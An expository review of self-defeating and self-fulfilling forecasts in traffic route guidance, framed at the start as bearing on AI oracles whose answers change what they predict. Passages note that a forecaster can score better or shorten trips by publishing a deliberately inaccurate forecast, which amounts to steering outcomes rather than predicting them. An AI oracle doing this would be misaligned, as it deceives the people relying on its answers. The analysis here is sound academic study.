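# Predictions that change their own outcomes: evidence from traffic route guidance and its bearing on AI oracles

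## How publishing a forecast can change what it forecasts

A published forecast can change the event it describes because people act on it. For example, if a radio announcer warns of a jam on one of two roads into a city, so many drivers can switch to the other road that the first one clears and the second one fills. Drivers who followed the warning then have a slower trip than those who missed it, and the warning turns out to be false even though the traffic counts behind it were sound.

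A forecast of rain changes how many people carry umbrellas but not whether it rains, whereas a traffic forecast can change the traffic by leading drivers to choose different roads. Crittin and Bierlaire (2001) draw this contrast in *New Algorithmic Approaches for the Anticipatory Route Guidance Generation Problem* to explain why route guidance (any message meant to affect drivers' choice of road) is hard to get right. Whoever writes the message has to predict both the traffic and what drivers will do when they hear the prediction.

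The same difficulty arises for an AI oracle, an AI system that only answers questions or makes forecasts. If people act on its answers, they can change the outcome it forecast, as happens with the traffic announcer but not with a weather service. Those answers are the only way the oracle affects the world.

The response function gives the outcome that follows from each forecast that might be published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write it as y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the forecast and y the outcome. A consistent forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it, so R(ŷ) = ŷ, which makes ŷ a fixed point of R. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes that outcome more likely.

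*Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance* (Bottom, 2000) reviews a 1997 analysis in which the transport researcher Leonid Engelson applied "self-fulfilling" to any forecast of travel times that comes true after drivers have heard it. That is wider than the ordinary sense, in which publishing the forecast helps make it come true. For example, an astronomer's date for the return of Halley's comet is still correct after publication, but publishing it does not cause the comet to return.

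### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town every morning by road A or road B. The trip takes 10 + 0.02x minutes on A and 15 + 0.01x minutes on B, where x is the number of drivers on that road. B is slower when empty, but each additional driver slows it less. Normally 500 drivers take each road, both trips last 20 minutes, and nobody has a reason to switch.

One morning an incident adds 6 minutes to A. If everyone kept to habit, A would take 26 minutes and B 20. The forecaster publishes one number, d, which is A's travel time minus B's. For each minute of forecast gap, s drivers leave A for B. The value of s depends on how many drivers hear the forecast, believe it and are willing to change their route. Each driver who switches takes 0.02 minutes off A and adds 0.01 to B, which narrows the gap by 0.03 minutes. Since sd drivers switch,

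actual gap = 6 − 0.03sd.

This is the response function. A forecaster who measures the incident perfectly and forgets about the reaction will publish 6.

| Forecast gap (min) | s | Drivers who leave A | Time on A | Time on B | Actual gap | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 23.00 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 23.6 | 21.2 | 2.4 | 22.11 |
| 3.75 | 20 | 75 | 24.5 | 20.75 | 3.75 | 22.34 |
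| 6 | 40 | 240 | 21.2 | 22.4 | −1.2 | 22.09 |
| 2.73 | 40 | 109 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 2.73 | 22.16 |

With s = 20, the forecast of 6 is badly off, but drivers still learn correctly which road is slower. With s = 40, 240 drivers leave A, which makes B the slower road by 1.2 minutes, so the forecast is wrong even about which road is slower. Traffic engineers call it overreaction when so many drivers respond to a message that congestion moves to the road they were sent to.

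A forecast d is consistent when the actual gap equals d, which gives d = 6/(1 + 0.03s). That is 3.75 minutes for s = 20 and about 2.73 minutes for s = 40. When the forecaster publishes 3.75 in the first case, 75 drivers leave A and the gap settles at 3.75. This forecast is self-fulfilling, since without it the gap would have been 6. Traffic is known as the standard self-defeating case because the obvious forecast, which ignores drivers' reactions, defeats itself.

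### Whether a public forecast can be correct at all

In a 1928 thesis, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it. The worry is that if a forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public will react to the adjusted forecast and falsify it too, and so on without end.

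Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton made the opposite case famous. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failed bank as proof that they were right. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that prompts behaviour that makes it true. He gave the self-defeating kind, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only a footnote, and sociologists have given it little attention since, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011).

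Merton was interested in how false beliefs do harm, above all in race relations. Two papers of 1954 returned to Morgenstern's question. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, worked with prices. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes a standard illustration from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot influence anyone, from public ones, which can. They assumed the forecaster could already make a perfect private prediction and asked whether a public one could also come true.

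Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where a published poll may draw voters towards the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (the underdog effect). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

The answer in both papers was yes, and both relied on a theorem in topology by L. E. J. Brouwer. For a single quantity, at least one consistent forecast exists if the possible values fill a closed, bounded range and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

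A square graph shows why, with the possible forecasts along the bottom edge and the possible outcomes up the side, on the same scale. Forecast and outcome are equal at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and nowhere else. The response function is a curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square. It starts on or above the diagonal, which begins in the lowest corner, and finishes on or below it, because the diagonal ends in the highest corner. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast directly below that point is consistent.

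The two-road example works the same way. With the incident in place, the gap is 21 minutes if all 1,000 drivers are on A and −9 if they are all on B, so it must lie between those values. When s = 40, a forecast of −9 would move 360 drivers to A and produce a gap of 16.8, which is above the diagonal. A forecast of 21 would move all 500 of A's drivers to B and produce a gap of −9, which is below it. The line crosses the diagonal at 2.73. Brouwer's theorem also covers many quantities at once, and Bottom describes how Engelson applied it to the travel times of a whole road network.

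The proof answers Morgenstern by showing that a consistent forecast exists, even if the regress never settles down. Buck (1963) read it as showing that the regress does settle down, which *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) called a "tempting mistake". In the two-road example, suppose the forecaster starts from 6 and keeps replacing each forecast with the outcome it would produce. With s = 20, the sequence runs 6, 2.4, 4.56, 3.26 and approaches the consistent forecast, 3.75. With s = 40, a consistent forecast still exists, at 2.73, but this procedure is a bad way to look for it. The sequence runs 6, −1.2, 7.44, −2.93 and gets further from 2.73 at every step, and drivers who heard those numbers broadcast in turn would swing back and forth between the roads.

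### Responses that jump

Harel accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its assumptions, especially continuity. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, so the outcome cannot vary smoothly. Newspapers round their poll figures, so those also change in steps. Shoppers treat the difference between $39.99 and $40 as more than a cent, so demand for a product changes abruptly between those prices.

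The objection that drivers come in whole numbers is weak when the group is large. In the two-road example, the consistent forecast for s = 40 requires 109.09 drivers to leave A. If 109 leave, the gap is still 2.73 minutes to two decimal places, and one driver more or less changes the gap by less than two seconds.

If drivers respond only to forecasts above a threshold, there may be no consistent forecast at all. Suppose drivers ignore any forecast gap under 3 minutes, and 240 of them leave A when the forecast is 3 or more. Every forecast below 3 then produces a gap of 6, and every forecast from 3 upwards produces −1.2. The curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast is consistent. Crittin and Bierlaire warn that a consistent forecast is not guaranteed on real road networks either, and that engineers in practice look for one that is nearly consistent. Continuity guarantees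 a consistent forecast, but a curve with jumps may still cross the diagonal elsewhere, so Harel concludes only that such cases need checking one at a time.

Perdomo shows that continuity is unnecessary if the forecaster may choose at random between forecasts and only has to be right on average. On the roads with the 3-minute threshold, the forecaster could publish 3 on about 42% of such mornings and 2.99 on the rest. The average gap would then be about 3 minutes, in line with the average forecast, but each morning's forecast would still miss by 3 or 4.2 minutes. Perdomo proves that some randomised forecast can always pass much stricter tests of this type, as long as the outcomes are bounded. Perdomo also proves that a forecast can pass these tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

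Some reactions to a forecast cannot be written down beforehand as a response function. Harel imagines a physicist who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, correctly judging that no existing technology can stop it, and an engineer who hears the news and invents one that can. This seems a fair limit on the theorem, but a mild one for commuters, who choose among a few known roads. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

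### What existence leaves open

Even where a consistent forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation of the market and how far suppliers will believe the announcement, since each degree of belief has a different consistent forecast. Likewise, the forecaster has to know s. A forecaster who takes s to be 20 when it is really 40 will publish 3.75 and see a gap of 1.5, an error of 2.25 minutes. Publishing 6 and ignoring the reaction would give an error of 7.2 minutes, so even a rough estimate of the response is worth having. Traffic engineers have since developed methods for computing nearly consistent forecasts on whole networks.

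There may also be several consistent forecasts, depending on the slope of the response function. If a higher forecast always leads to a lower outcome, as on the two roads, the curve falls while the diagonal rises, so they can meet only once. If a higher forecast leads to a higher outcome, they can meet many times. Palacio-Vera traces the difference to two kinds of people. Some do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam would like to, and some do the same, as depositors do in a bank run. In Merton's parable, the rumour that the bank was failing was correct, but an announcement that it was safe would also have been correct if people had believed it, so a forecaster concerned only with accuracy would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

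The theorem also does not show that a consistent forecast is good for anybody. It may not even earn the forecaster the best score for accuracy. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines strictly proper scoring rules, which score probability forecasts so that honest reporting is the single best policy as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The paper proves that, for every such rule, there are situations with exactly one consistent forecast in which the forecaster would score higher by publishing a different one.

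The last column of the table shows that average trips are slightly shorter under the false forecast of 6 than under the consistent forecast. With s = 20, the average is 22.11 minutes under the false forecast and 22.34 under the consistent one. With s = 40, the false forecast is still better by about four seconds, even though so many drivers switch that B becomes the slower road. An extra driver slows A twice as much as B, so the average trip gets shorter when more people leave A than would under an accurate forecast. The average is lowest, at just under 22 minutes, when about 183 drivers switch. A forecaster who published 6 to shorten trips would be steering traffic rather than predicting it, and the effect would probably not last, since s depends on drivers believing the forecasts.

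## Broadcasting current travel times on two parallel roads

Many traffic broadcasts report the latest measured travel times, not a forecast, but drivers use those times to predict the trip ahead. On two parallel roads, this can start a cycle in which each road jams in turn.

Suppose a board at the fork shows how long the last car to finish each road took. At 8:00 it shows 26 minutes for road A and 20 for road B. Both figures are correct, but they come from cars that set off at 7:34 and 7:40. Most drivers who read the board take B, and a queue builds there. The cars in the queue have not finished yet, so the board still shows 20 minutes for B and drivers keep taking it. From about 8:25 the delayed cars start leaving B, and its figure jumps. By then A has emptied. Drivers now take A until the cars caught in its new queue reach the end and the figures reverse again.

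Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, credit the term "overreaction" to a 1991 paper by the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva, André de Palma and Isam Kaysi. Drivers can overreact in this sense even if each chooses sensibly from the posted travel times, because nobody at the fork knows which road the others will take.

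### When the swings die out and when they grow

The two-road example produces the same cycle if the forecaster publishes the gap observed the morning before. Suppose the 6 extra minutes on A come from roadworks that last for weeks. The first morning has no message, and each later morning's message is the gap in the row above.

| Morning | Gap, s = 20 (min) | Gap, s = 40 (min) | Total travel time, s = 40 (driver-minutes) |
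|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no message) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 23,000 |
| 2 | 2.40 | −1.20 | 22,088 |
| 3 | 4.56 | 7.44 | 23,597 |
| 4 | 3.26 | −2.93 | 22,383 |
| 5 | 4.04 | 9.51 | 24,700 |
| 6 | 3.58 | −5.42 | 23,158 |
| 7 | 3.85 | 12.50 | 26,791 |
| 8 | 3.69 | −9.00 | 25,000 |
| 9 | 3.79 | 16.80 | 30,848 |
| 10 | 3.73 | −9.00 | 25,000 |

With s = 20, the forecaster gets close to the consistent forecast of 3.75 without knowing anything about how drivers respond. With s = 40, the swings grow until, on the eighth morning, every driver is on B and each trip takes 25 minutes. After the next day's message that A is 9 minutes faster, 360 of B's usual drivers switch to A, and the 860 people on A spend 33.2 minutes each. These two patterns then alternate daily for as long as the roadworks last, and the average trip is nearly 5 minutes longer than with no message. However, the first morning of broadcasting goes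 better than it would have with no message, so a one-day trial would have looked like a success.

The two cases differ because the response function has a different slope in each. Let d\* be the consistent forecast and k the slope. If the published gap misses d\* by e, the actual gap misses it by ke. The forecaster publishes that gap the next morning, so the next miss is k²e, and after n mornings it is kⁿe. The miss shrinks towards zero if k is between −1 and 1, and grows if k is outside that range. In the example R(d) = 6 − 0.03sd, so k = −0.03s, which is −0.6 for s = 20 and −1.2 for s = 40. The dividing line is at s = 33⅓, where k = −1 and the gap would alternate between 6 and 0 indefinitely.

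If the response function is a curve, the rule uses the slope at d\* and holds for messages that start close enough to d\*. The outcome alternates because the slope is negative. A positive slope above 1 would push the outcome further in the same direction each time, as in Merton's bank run, where each report of withdrawals leads more depositors to withdraw their money.

The slope depends on the roads as well as the drivers. A larger audience raises s, and heavier traffic would typically raise the 0.03, since an extra car causes more delay on a nearly full road. A broadcast that has worked for years could therefore start to cause swings even if the operator runs it the same way. The rule also suggests why informing only some drivers may help. If s is 40 when everyone hears the message, and falls in proportion to the audience, the swings die out once fewer than five in six drivers hear it.

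### Simulated roads with an information board

Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2000), in *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario*, simulated drivers and an information board. Later researchers adopted the design, which Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009) describe in detail in *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems*. At each time step, a new car arrives at a fork and takes one of two routes of equal length. Each car posts its travel time on the board as it leaves its route. "Dynamic" drivers choose the route with the shorter posted time, while "static" drivers ignore the board and choose at random. The experimenter sets the share of dynamic drivers.

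Wahle and colleagues analysed correlations in the simulated traffic and concluded that information can destabilise it. Overall performance fell, although the information was supposed to spread cars more efficiently. A doctoral thesis on the same two-route scenario, *Information in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, attributes this loss to "concentration", in which informed drivers crowd onto one route.

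Dong and colleagues ran their own version in which half the drivers were dynamic and both routes shared a single exit. Each route was a row of 2,000 cells, each 7.5 metres long. Cars sped up when they could, slowed to avoid the car in front and occasionally braked at random. When the board showed completed travel times, the flow on both routes swung up and down. The swings continued in two runs with more current data. In one, every car sent in its speed at every step and the board showed the average for each route. In the other, the board showed a congestion score based on the size of the clusters of cars standing nose to tail. Even a current reading describes the road before the drivers now at the fork have reached its far end. The shared exit probably made the swings worse, because only one car could leave at each step and queues formed there.

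The design is somewhat biased against finding a benefit from information, though. The routes are equally long and static drivers choose at random, so without a board the traffic already splits about evenly, which is close to the best possible split. Krall and colleagues make the same point about their own model of two identical roads, where information can only do harm. When they made one road twice as slow as the other in the absence of traffic, even old reports helped drivers avoid the worse road.

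They also simulated a five-by-five grid of junctions in which the central streets attract more traffic. When reports were nearly current, the grid could carry less traffic as the share of informed drivers fell. When reports were older, it could carry the most traffic with only some drivers informed, because the uninformed drivers chose at random and diluted the overreaction of the rest. With very old reports, a grid where nobody had information could outperform one where everybody did. An earlier agent-based simulation, *Information impact on transportation systems* (2015), also found cases where informing everyone was no better than informing no one, and perhaps worse. The best share of informed drivers depends on how old the reports are and how unequal the roads are, so no single share seems to suit every city.

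### How old the information has to be

In the two-road example a whole day passes between messages, but on a real road the reports may be only minutes old. Krall and colleagues work out how much delay makes traffic unstable on two identical roads. In their model, cars arrive at a constant rate and divide between the roads according to travel times that are τ old. Travel time on each road rises steeply with the number of cars on it. Below a critical delay, a small imbalance between the roads fades away, perhaps after a few swings. Above that delay, the swings grow until both roads jam. At the critical delay, each full swing lasts roughly twice the delay plus a constant, because drivers keep favouring one road until the reports show that it is crowded, and then do the same with the other.

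Near an even split, their equations reduce to one line. If u is the number of excess cars on one road,

du/dt = −a·u(t) − b·u(t − τ).

Here a measures how fast excess cars leave the far end of the road, and b measures how strongly drivers avoid the reported excess. If the board kept showing an excess of u₀, the road would settle at −(b/a)u₀, where the two terms cancel, so the slope of the response function in this model is −b/a. As before, the equation implies that the even split is stable however old the reports are if b is smaller than a, but only up to some critical delay if b is larger.

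With the parameters in the paper, b exceeds a when inflow is above about 76% of the two roads' combined capacity. At 85%, the critical delay is about 5.5 times the travel time on an empty road. For a road that takes 20 minutes when empty, the reports would have to be nearly two hours old, which seems unlikely for a navigation app.

The critical delay depends heavily on how readily drivers switch roads, and the drivers in this model are rather reluctant to. If one of those 20-minute roads became 20 minutes slower than the other, 27% of drivers would still choose it. If a difference of only 4 minutes produced the same split, the critical delay would drop to about 13 minutes, well within the time a car takes to finish the road and report. Whether the theory predicts trouble on a given pair of roads therefore depends on how responsive drivers are, which is an input to the theory that researchers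 can only get from surveys and experiments.

Late reports are not even necessary for swings. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, assume that apps always know the current state of the roads and that drivers shift gradually towards the faster one. Let r be the share of arriving drivers who take A, z the density of traffic on B minus the density on A, and λ the total inflow. When both roads are congested,

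dz/dt = λ(1 − 2r) and dr/dt = r(1 − r)z.

As long as B is the more crowded road, z is positive and r keeps rising. By the time the two roads are equally crowded, perhaps 90% of drivers are heading for A, so A overshoots and the same thing happens in reverse. The swings neither grow nor fade, because z²/2 − λ ln(r(1 − r)) stays constant throughout. (The 2020 text prints this formula with a sign error, which does not affect the conclusion.)

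The cycle persists because a congested road in this model discharges cars at a fixed maximum rate, however full it is. In the delay equation's notation, a is zero, so nothing damps the swings. In free-flowing traffic, a fuller road discharges more cars, and Bianchin and Pasqualetti find that the swings die out. The cycle can therefore last only while both roads stay congested. They propose limiting how fast apps redirect drivers as congestion changes, which removed the swings in a simulated network of seven roads.

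Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, extend the analysis to any number of parallel roads with free-flowing traffic. Let ℓ be the most that the published number can change per unit of traffic density, η the responsiveness of drivers, and μ the least that a road's outflow rises per unit of density. They prove that if ℓ < 2μ/(λη), the traffic has at most one equilibrium, and that it is stable. Rearranged as ληℓ/(2μ) < 1, this is the slope rule again, and higher inflow λ or responsiveness η makes it harder to satisfy. Traffic that does not meet the condition may still be stable.

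The bound applies to the published number, so an operator can satisfy it by publishing something other than the real travel time. In a numerical example with five roads, Garjani and colleagues choose messages that keep every road flowing freely, with a penalty for straying too far from the truth. They describe the result as preserving credibility, but the message for the busiest road is a constant 6 time units when a trip takes about 3.8, and regular users would presumably notice.

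### Hall's objection

By the mid-1990s, several simulations had suggested that a traffic information service could do harm if too many drivers used it. Hall (1996), in *Route choice and advanced traveler information systems*, objected that such results can come from what the simulation assumes drivers are told. He proved that on a simple network of parallel roads, giving accurate information to more drivers cannot make the network perform worse. However, performance might worsen if more drivers are given instantaneous travel times, which are what a board of current conditions shows. He therefore considered it moot to look for the best share of drivers to inform.

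The two-road example supports him on where the harm comes from. With s = 40 and yesterday's gap as the message, the total eventually averages about 27,900 driver-minutes a morning. If the forecaster instead published the consistent forecast of 2.73, the same drivers, responding just as strongly, would need about 22,160. With a consistent forecast, the total falls from 23,000 to a minimum of 21,992 as s rises, then climbs back to at most 22,000. So in this example drivers can respond too strongly even to accurate information, but this adds at most half a second per driver.

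None of the later models refutes the proof, because they all give drivers current or outdated travel times. But the proof is of little practical help to anyone running a broadcast, because accurate information here means the travel time a driver will actually experience. That time depends on what other informed drivers do, so better sensors cannot supply it. The swings in the simulations of Dong and colleagues persisted even with data from every car at every step, and those in the model of Bianchin and Pasqualetti arise with no reporting delay. To meet Hall's condition, the operator has to forecast travel times and account for the forecast's own effect on them.

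The proof also covers only parallel roads. In the standard example of Braess' paradox, six drivers share two routes and each trip takes 83 minutes. A new link then opens a third route. Drivers spread out until no one can gain by switching, and every trip takes 92 minutes, so all six would be better off if none of them knew about the link. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated networks of this shape and found that drivers given information like that from navigation apps still ended up in the slower state.

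A forecast can help even when it is not fully accurate. Dong and colleagues added a board that showed a forecast of each route's congestion score. The control centre made the forecast by simulating the coming traffic, assuming drivers would react to current scores. Drivers in the main simulation reacted to the forecast instead, so the forecast was not consistent with how they behaved. The board still removed most of the swings and gave the highest flow of all the boards they tried.

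Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Prediction Feedback in Multi-Route Intelligent Traffic Systems*, repeated the test with more routes. On three routes, prediction raised the average number of cars on each from about 230 to 870. Flow was again higher and steadier than under any other board, but cars moved the slowest, at about 0.7 cells per step. The routes served more cars, but each driver who entered had a longer trip. The best forecasting horizon rose quickly with the number of routes, from about 60 steps on two routes to 260 on three and 1,020 on four. Dong and colleagues conclude that the method stops working when the horizon reaches the time a car takes to cross a fairly clear route, roughly 1,000 steps, because the cars now at the fork will have left before the time being forecast.

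### Evidence from real roads

The results so far come from theory or simulation, and there is much less evidence that information makes jams alternate on real roads. Bianchin and Pasqualetti make one comparison with field data, plotting their model's output against traffic density from sensors on two westbound freeways in Southern California, SR 60 and I-10, on Friday 6 March 2020. The output followed the readings closely enough that they called the model consistent with real traffic.

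This is weak evidence that apps caused the swings, because it covers one day on one pair of roads and includes no comparison to a period before apps were common. According to *Impact of Information on Topology-Induced Traffic Oscillations*, traffic between two intersections joined by two parallel roads can oscillate without any information, merely because of the layout, if the split of drivers between the roads falls within a certain range. The paper then makes some drivers respond to current conditions and finds six further patterns, depending on how many do. The swings persist in some patterns and decay in others, and only one pattern is both stable and makes full use of the road space. Information can therefore calm an oscillation as well as cause one, and we can't tell which has happened from a record of alternating jams.

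A better test would need to observe drivers' choices. The California sensors recorded traffic density, but the share of drivers choosing each freeway came from the model. The readings do not separate drivers who followed an app from those who took their usual road.

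## How drivers respond to traffic reports in surveys and laboratories

Whether a traffic message sets off swings depends largely on s, the number of drivers who change roads for each minute of reported difference. Researchers have mostly studied such responses by asking commuters about jams they remember or imagine, and by having volunteers choose between roads on a screen.

### What commuters did and what they said they would do

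In February 1993, researchers gave mail-back questionnaires to rush-hour drivers crossing the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. *Commuters' Normal and Shift Decisions in Unexpected Congestion* (Polydoropoulou, Ben-Akiva and colleagues, 1996) analyses the answers of 1,492 drivers who had run into unexpected congestion. At the time, most radio stations and some television channels reported jams, but only in general terms, without travel times for whole trips.

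About 20% of these drivers had a chance to take another road once they knew of the jam, and most of them (17% of the sample) did. Half of the switchers returned to their usual road before the end of the trip. Some had little choice, because the bridge is the main road into the city from the north and drivers could only switch before or after it. In an earlier survey in Chicago, where drivers had more alternatives, 42.5% switched. The same report could therefore produce a very different s in two cities.

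How drivers learned of the jam also mattered. Nearly half learned of it only by seeing it, which was often too late to leave the road. Those who heard about it on the radio first had roughly two and a half times the odds of switching, other things being equal. Khattak, Schofer and Koppelman (1993), in *Commuters' enroute diversion and return decisions*, also found that radio reports prompted more diversion than the sight of congestion.

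The questionnaire then asked drivers to imagine the same trip with an accurate device in the car, which could display one of five messages.

| Message | Would definitely switch | Might switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected congestion on your usual road | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Length of the delay | 38% | 14% | 52% |
| Length of the delay now and in 15 and 30 minutes | 41% | 14% | 55% |
| Length of the delay, and travel time on your best alternative | 40% | 18% | 58% |
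| Advice to take your best alternative | 43% | 18% | 61% |

Stating the delay as a number nearly doubled drivers' response, but adding a forecast to that number made little difference. Polydoropoulou and colleagues concluded that drivers would rather see figures for both roads and decide for themselves than take advice. The evidence for this is weak, since slightly more people responded to advice than to the figures in the raw answers, and advice came a close second in the statistical model.

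The choice of message alone could make traffic unstable. Suppose a vague warning gives s = 20 on the two roads from the earlier example. If advice raised s in the same proportion as in these answers, s would be about 45, well above 33⅓, the point beyond which publishing the previous morning's gap makes the swings grow.

But people may not do what they say. The first message was about as informative as the radio reports of the time, and 27% said they would or might switch, compared with the 17% who really had. *Driver response to variable message sign information in London* reports a much larger gap. When electronic roadside signs displayed a real warning, only a third of drivers saw it, and the number who diverted was a fifth of the number predicted from a questionnaire. The researchers suspected that the questionnaire's low response rate had inflated the prediction. In another British city,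 which had just installed such signs, a similar prediction was about right.

An error as large as London's can be worse than having no estimate of s. Suppose a questionnaire gives an s of 40 for the two roads when the true value is 8. The forecaster publishes a gap of 2.73 minutes and the actual gap is 5.35, a miss of 2.62 minutes. If the forecaster had ignored drivers' reaction and published 6, the gap would have been 4.56, a miss of 1.44.

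### The Bonn experiments

Surveys record one driver's choice at a time, so they can't show what happens when everyone's choice affects everyone else's trip. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, studied this at the University of Bonn. They ran 12 sessions, each with 18 people, mostly law and economics students, who chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With m people on the main road and n on the side road, the travel times were

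main road: 6 + 2m, side road: 12 + 3n.

The students did not see these formulas, but they knew from their instructions that more traffic made either road slower and that the main road was faster if both carried equal traffic. The working paper *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2002) reprints the instructions. Each round paid 40 units minus the travel time, and each unit was worth 0.015 German marks. Students earned about 40 marks on average for an hour and a half, including 13 that did not depend on their choices.

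With 12 people on the main road and 6 on the side road, both trips take 30 units and nobody can gain by switching. In this equilibrium, everyone earns 10 per round. The screen showed each student the last travel time on the road they had taken in six sessions, and on both roads in the other six.

| | Own road only | Both roads | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 5.98 | 6.06 | 6 |
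| Standard deviation of that number | 1.78 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Average number who changed roads per round | 4.82 | 4.27 | – |
| Average payoff per round | 9.11 | 9.24 | 10 |

The average number of students on each road came very close to equilibrium, but the numbers kept fluctuating to the end of every session. One person too many on the side road makes it 5 units slower than the main road, so with a standard deviation of 1.7 people, the roads typically differed by 8 or 9 units on a 30-unit trip. A forecast of 30 units for both roads every round would have been right on average but badly wrong in most rounds. The fluctuations account for nearly all of the lost payoff, but they lengthened the average trip by only about 3%.

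*Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) reports newer experiments in which traffic again oscillated without settling. The 17 groups, each with 16 or 24 members, chose between two or three roads for 75 to 110 rounds and saw full results after every round.

### Drivers who leave and drivers who stay

A student who has just had a slow trip may leave the road, expecting it to be crowded again, or stay, expecting everyone else to leave. Selten and colleagues call the first response direct and the second contrary. Contrary responders also tend to leave a road after a good trip, since they expect it to attract a crowd.

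To see which students did what, Selten and colleagues counted four things: how often each one left after a bad trip (a), stayed after a good one (b), left after a good one (c) and stayed after a bad one (d). A bad trip was one that paid less than 10. They then computed a standard measure of association, Yule's Q:

Q = (ab − cd)/(ab + cd).

The score runs from +1 for purely direct responses to −1 for purely contrary ones. Of the students, 44% were direct responders (above 0.5), 14% were contrary (below −0.5) and 42% fell in between. Four students never changed roads and have no score.

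The two types' responses partly cancel out. If each minute of reported delay on road A leads 50 drivers to avoid it and 10 contrary drivers to take it, s is 40, and a traffic count shows only that net figure. A forecaster who knows s but not the mix could predict wrongly if the mix changes.

How people respond to traffic reports may well change, since these habits can come from experience. Selten and colleagues simulated 18 identical players who could always take the main road, always take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily, and who repeated whatever had paid well. The players developed different habits, and the simulation matched the real sessions on six measures, including the average Q. This took some tuning, as only one of 12,100 combinations of starting preferences produced the match. Learning could therefore have produced the two types without any difference in personality,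 though Selten and colleagues think some students probably already had such tendencies.

Showing students both travel times had little effect on these results. The average Q was 0.28 either way, though students changed roads somewhat less often, probably because they no longer had to drive on the other road to learn its travel time. In all 12 sessions, students who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

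The follow-up study *Volatile Decision Dynamics* (Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, 2002) found that a different kind of information worked much better. It used nine players, with six on one road and three on the other in equilibrium. The screen showed what a player would have earned by joining the other road, instead of that road's last result. In equilibrium each player earned 10, but the screen showed that a player who switched would have earned only 4 or 6. Players changed roads less, and average payoffs rose three times as much as they had when players saw only the results for both roads.

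This remedy depends on the size of the group. When one of nine players moves, the payoff on the other road drops sharply. But when one of 1,000 drivers moves to road A in the two-road example, the trip there gets only 0.02 minutes longer, which would deter nobody. A traffic service would have to show what happens if a sizeable group switches, so it would need to know how many drivers are likely to switch.

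### Showing whether a queue is growing

Drivers might also overreact less if they knew whether a queue was growing or shrinking. *Experimental Analysis Of Route-Choice Behaviour Using Trend Information With Jam Length* (Ahn, Uno and Kurauchi, 2013) tested this with 60 people and two imaginary routes, one 15 km long and often congested, the other 20 km long and steadier. Each person made 20 choices with no information, 20 with the length of each queue, and 20 with both the queue lengths and an arrow showing the trend. Three groups of 20 people received information of differing accuracy.

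The arrow's effect is easiest to see in cases where the longer queue was shrinking and the shorter one was growing. People chose the longer queue in 6.2% of these cases when both kinds of information were accurate, 11.8% when only the arrow was accurate, and 11.6% when neither was. Even these small shares may overstate the arrow's effect, because people tended to accept an extra kilometre or two of queue on the shorter route even without an arrow.

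Participants also had to predict their travel time before each choice, and the arrows influenced these predictions more clearly. In all three groups, people predicted a quicker trip when the arrow showed the longer queue shrinking. But in a statistical model of their choices, that arrow had a significant effect only in the two groups for whom it was accurate. People in the third group apparently used the arrow in their predictions but didn't act on it.

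Ahn and colleagues suggest that arrows could relieve the alternating jams that current reports can cause. Their experiment could not test this, because the computer drew travel times from a fixed distribution and participants' choices did not affect anyone's trip. They also warn that arrows may confuse drivers who have three or more routes to compare.

### How trust changes the response

Chen and Mahmassani (1999) tested trust more directly in *Dynamics of Urban Commuter Behavior Under Real-Time Traffic Information*, using an interactive simulator. They recruited 124 commuting employees of the University of Texas at Austin, who drove simulated morning trips in small groups on three parallel highways among 10,800 simulated commuters. The system gave participants either travel times or a recommended highway, and they chose a route up to five times per trip.

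Participants took the route the system rated best in 76.0% of their choices. They did so at every opportunity on 42.0% of trips and never on 3.1%. These figures overstate the system's influence because participants already on the best route complied by doing nothing, and compliance was much lower when it meant switching routes.

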